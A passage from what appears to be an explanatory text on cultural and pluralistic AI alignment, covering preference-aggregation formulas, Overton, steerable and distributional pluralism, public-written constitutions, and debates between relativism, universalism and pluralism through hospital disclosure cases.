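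Averaging, which the voting system for car crashes used, takes account of how strongly people feel. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas that includes the ordinary average. If n people give an outcome the scores j₁ to jₙ, its overall value is:

value = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

α sets how much inequality matters. At 0 the formula gives the average, at 1 it gives the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores), and as α grows without limit only the worst-off person's score counts. In the next table, three patients give "patient first" scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and all three give "together" a score of 0.6.

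| Option | α = 0 | α = 1 | α unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient first | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Together | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The winner changes when α passes about 0.2, and the engineer can't determine which α to use from a survey of what patients prefer. The formula also works only if one person's 0.9 means the same as another's. Sorensen and colleagues warn that, with a plain average, a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh many with moderate ones, while majority rule can lead to a tyranny of the majority.

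### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

A conversational model doesn't always have to choose one set of values over another. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways one model can serve people with different values.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some, though not conclusive, evidence for it, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. If the son asks how families usually handle such news, the assistant could describe several approaches and the reasons for each. This suits advice well, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision gives weak views the same standing as strong ones. The approach also can't settle whether to tell the son the result,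 because the assistant must either disclose it or withhold it.

A *steerable* model adopts a perspective that someone chooses, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use, and the country prompts in the previous section are an example. Sorensen and colleagues see a risk of stereotyping when the chosen group is too broad. Developers must also decide which perspectives to exclude, since few would want a model that anyone can steer toward racial hatred.

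A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If 55% of Danes prefer A, it answers A 55% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but few people would want a hospital to tell the family first for a random 45% of patients. The model would also express harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

Training can push a model away from this third kind of pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues used questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected to compare several models before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Gemma 7B's distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and its distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Japanese and American answers were only 0.26 apart. The other models moved the same way, though GPT-3 hardly moved on the Japanese and American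 answers. The models were a poor substitute for asking people, though they are old, and giving consistent answers doesn't necessarily make a chatbot worse.

For the first kind, an earlier system combined a general model with several models of particular communities and needed another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views by itself.

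### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also let the public decide what a model should do. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tried this with Anthropic's technique of training a model on a "constitution", a written list of principles. The model first trains on answers revised to fit the principles. It then learns by reinforcement, using feedback from an AI that judges its answers against the principles instead of from people who choose between answers.

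The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant suggestions. A program then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

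consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Multiplying the groups' levels of support protects the smaller group. If two thirds of participants are in group 1, and a statement is supported by 95% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, then 70% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.19 (0.95 × 0.20). The cutoff was 0.723, about what a statement scores if 85% of each group supports it. The researchers chose that cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

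The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well on language and mathematics. However, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. So a model that does more of what people ask for can score worse on the kind of survey that researchers use to measure cultural alignment.

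*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That seems too harsh, since the formula does protect groups, but it protects only those that the program finds. If a minority makes up 5% of each group and all its members object to a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.90. The formula also favours statements that few people dispute. A rule about telling families first would probably have dropped out, leaving the model without guidance where guidance matters most. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles and that they left the model to resolve conflicts between them. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

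The sample was entirely American, but later exercises have been more international. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of several sensitive messages. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI had a model rank the same replies according to its Model Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. If this figure refers to pairs of replies, guessing would give 50%. The model had also been trained on human preferences, so that training, rather than the Model Spec, may explain some of the agreement. Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual content and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected others, but didn't check the final wording with the participants. It looked for preferences that people shared and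 left the disagreements, including cultural divides, for later.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* is broader, covering more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds, but it describes how people live with AI and contains no rules for a model.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constitution for a Danish national language model that would keep disagreements on record. It would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who proposed each and why. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The model could then present the versions, use the main one by default, or hand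 the case to a person. An underdetermined provision stays open until someone knows where and how the model will be used.

For the hospital, handing the case to a nurse would often be best. So far Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only with simulated citizens. It stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith, which is a lot to assume about a real committee.

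### When a popular norm harms a minority

Procedures can settle what to do when people disagree about a diagnosis, but they're less reassuring when most people want something that would hurt a few. Suppose 80% of people in some country believe a family should know if one of its members is gay, and families there often beat gay relatives or throw them out. A young man's medical record shows he is gay, and his father asks the clinic's assistant what the doctor wrote.

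*Moral relativism* is the view that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of a particular culture. By the majority's standards, the assistant should tell the father. A relativist can reply that a culture's standards include more than its current opinions. The same society may believe that parents must protect their children, and a local critic could use that belief to argue against the practice. But then the 80% majority is no longer enough to decide what the assistant should do. The young man may also belong to a group with its own norms about keeping such secrets, and relativism doesn't determine which group's norms count.

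A relativist can't consistently demand that everyone respect other cultures, because that demand is a universal standard, even though many people find relativism attractive for its apparent tolerance. Relativism is more persuasive as a warning against imposing one's own categories on other people. Schmer-Galunder criticises AI researchers for doing this, and admits that anthropologists did the same to the peoples they studied, largely in the service of colonial governments.

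*Universalism* holds that some standards apply everywhere, and its best-known version today is human rights. On this view the assistant must refuse to tell the father, because doing so would violate the young man's privacy and endanger him. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) notes the common criticism that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights favours Western liberal values. But where an idea came from doesn't show whether it is right, and the person asking for protection here is a local. A more practical problem is that rights are general. They settle the young man's case clearly, but are much less clear about the cancer patient, who may have both a right to know her diagnosis and a right not to know it.

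Human-rights language may also have the small technical advantage that language models distort it less. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise texts from different cultures. Its summaries presented an Australian gun policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control, but they mostly preserved the values in United Nations documents. The researchers suggest that wording negotiated by many countries is harder to distort. A handful of texts tested on one old model can't establish that, and the model may instead have preserved those values because it had seen more writing of that kind.

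*Ethical pluralism* lies between the other two. Johnson and colleagues describe it as the view that several values can be legitimate and can conflict, although some may be more coherent, more inclusive or better suited to a situation than others. In the version most relevant here, cultures share values such as care and fairness but realise them differently. This version handles the cancer case well, since telling the son first and telling the mother first can both be ways of caring for her. Younas, who rejects both relativism and the imposition of Western principles, thinks that cultures can work out such values together. But he offers this as an orientation rather than a procedure, and an assistant has to respond before cultures have finished working them out.

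The young man's case is harder for pluralism. The father may sincerely believe that he is caring for his son by finding out. To reject this as a form of care, a pluralist has to say that beatings don't count as care whatever the family thinks, which is a universal standard. The most workable position for a machine is probably pluralism above a floor of basic rights. People will still disagree about which rights are basic, but that is a narrower dispute than one about all of morality.

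### From "most people believe it" to "the system should do it"

The philosopher David Hume observed that a statement about what is the case doesn't by itself imply one about what ought to be. Getting from "80% of people here think families should know" to "the assistant should tell the father" requires another premise, such as "systems should do what most people here believe". The survey provides no evidence for that premise. Some of the 80% may also have their facts wrong, for example if they think doctors can cure homosexuality. Others may want families to know but not from a machine.

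A serious reply, based on democratic legitimacy, is that people who have to live under a common rule have a claim to decide it, whether or not they are right. If a country's citizens don't decide how its public hospitals use AI, a company abroad probably will, and it has a weaker claim.

This reply supports a good deal of local control, but it doesn't justify having a system simply follow survey results. Survey respondents answer questions that someone else wrote, without the chance that citizens in a democracy have to hear arguments, organise, and reverse a decision at the next election. Democracies usually also protect some rights from the majority. Beltoft and colleagues follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a norm is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned discussion. The norm about gay relatives seems to fail this test, because the young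 man could hardly agree to it.

Beltoft and colleagues would treat human rights as settled, so participants couldn't vote them away. That raises the question of who settled them before anyone took part. They admit that every constitution starts with this problem, because nobody has the authority to found it until it has been founded. They ask designers to be open about who gave them their mandate and how much power participants really have. By that standard, OpenAI consulted people but kept the power to decide.

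A reasonable rule would be for the system to refuse when following a norm would seriously harm someone who hasn't agreed to it, especially if the harm is hard to undo. If the assistant tells the father that it doesn't discuss other adults' records, he can still ask his son, whereas a disclosure can't be taken back. Under the same rule, the assistant can follow a cancer patient's wish that her sons handle everything, but must refuse their request to deceive her if she has asked for the truth. The rule doesn't settle what to do when nobody has asked the patient what she wants. Refusing isn't always safe either, since withholding a warning can also do serious harm.

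### Is culture a list of parameters?

All of this assumes that a culture has norms that a system could follow or refuse, which is doubtful if values arise in social practice, as Schmer-Galunder argues. Her clearest example is gift exchange. People who receive a gift usually owe one in return, but they are supposed to wait, because repaying it at once turns the gift into a purchase. A program that recorded only the obligation to reciprocate would therefore give advice that spoils the relationship.

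Families may treat bad news in a similar way. Suppose a daughter learns of her mother's cancer first and spends two weeks finding the right moment to tell her, consulting her aunts and cooking for her mother in the meantime. A system with a rule of "family first, then the patient" might message the mother as soon as the daughter has read the result. That would follow the rule exactly but defeat its purpose, which is to let the family choose when to tell her.

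Schmer-Galunder also argues that many values have a right amount, so more is not always better. In Aristotle's account, courage is a fitting response to danger, and taking more risks doesn't necessarily make a person braver. She adds that once a measure of a value becomes a target, a powerful optimiser will find ways to raise the measure that have little to do with the value, as the tax simulation did when it made society "fair" by impoverishing honest taxpayers.

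An engineer can reply that every system she deploys embodies some choice about values, whether or not anyone writes it down. Answering the son and refusing him both reflect a view about his mother's privacy. Beltoft and colleagues make this argument for national constitutions. They say that without a deliberate one, a country gets, at best, the norms of whichever company built the model.

The reply shows that the engineer can't avoid choosing, but not that her parameters capture the culture. She could also leave the decision to a nurse who knows the family instead of automating it. The objection seems most damaging to a system that maximises a score for family duty, and less damaging to one that has a few firm limits, asks questions and passes difficult cases to people. The second kind of system doesn't need a complete description of the culture, because it leaves most of the interpretation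 to those who live in it.

### Frozen norms, stereotypes and official cultures

Even a fair description of a culture can do harm once a machine acts on it. Johnson and colleagues worry that developers who hard-code today's mainstream norms will constrain how those norms develop. An assistant that had followed Japanese opinion from 2000 could have slowed the move toward telling patients first, since people learn what is normal partly from what hospitals do. Later surveys might then have found more support for the old norm, which would have seemed to justify the assistant's behaviour. *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* adds that surveys like these can't capture how users' behaviour and an AI system influence each other. Regular updates would help only if some of the new evidence came from people who hadn't been exposed to the system.

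The 45% of people who got the wrong option in the two-country example show the risk of stereotyping by nationality. The risk is greater for people who have left a country, often because they disagreed with its norms. A woman who moved from Riyadh to Stockholm to live more independently would not want an assistant to consult her brother because she speaks Arabic. A system can reduce this risk by using nationality only to decide what to ask about, as the CARESSES robot did.

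Governments pose a different problem when they define culture for their citizens, because their account may not match what people think. In the survey that Durmus and colleagues used, more Russians accepted sex between unmarried adults than rejected it, so an official who declared it contrary to national values would be speaking for a minority. A ministry might also announce that respect for authority is a national value and require every chatbot to discourage complaints about officials. If it described this as protection from foreign values, a developer eager to respect local culture might find it hard to object.

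Beltoft and colleagues argue that a public national model can have a democratic legitimacy that a company's model can't. That is plausible for Denmark, but much less so for a country where people can't safely disagree with the government. Their record of minority versions would help to detect abuse, because a group that loses in every revision would be visible in the document. But a government that controls the process could keep dissent out of the record, and people who fear punishment may not voice any. In such a country, a survey showing 90% support for a norm is weak evidence that people hold it, and a developer has more reason to prevent the government from lowering the floor of basic rights.
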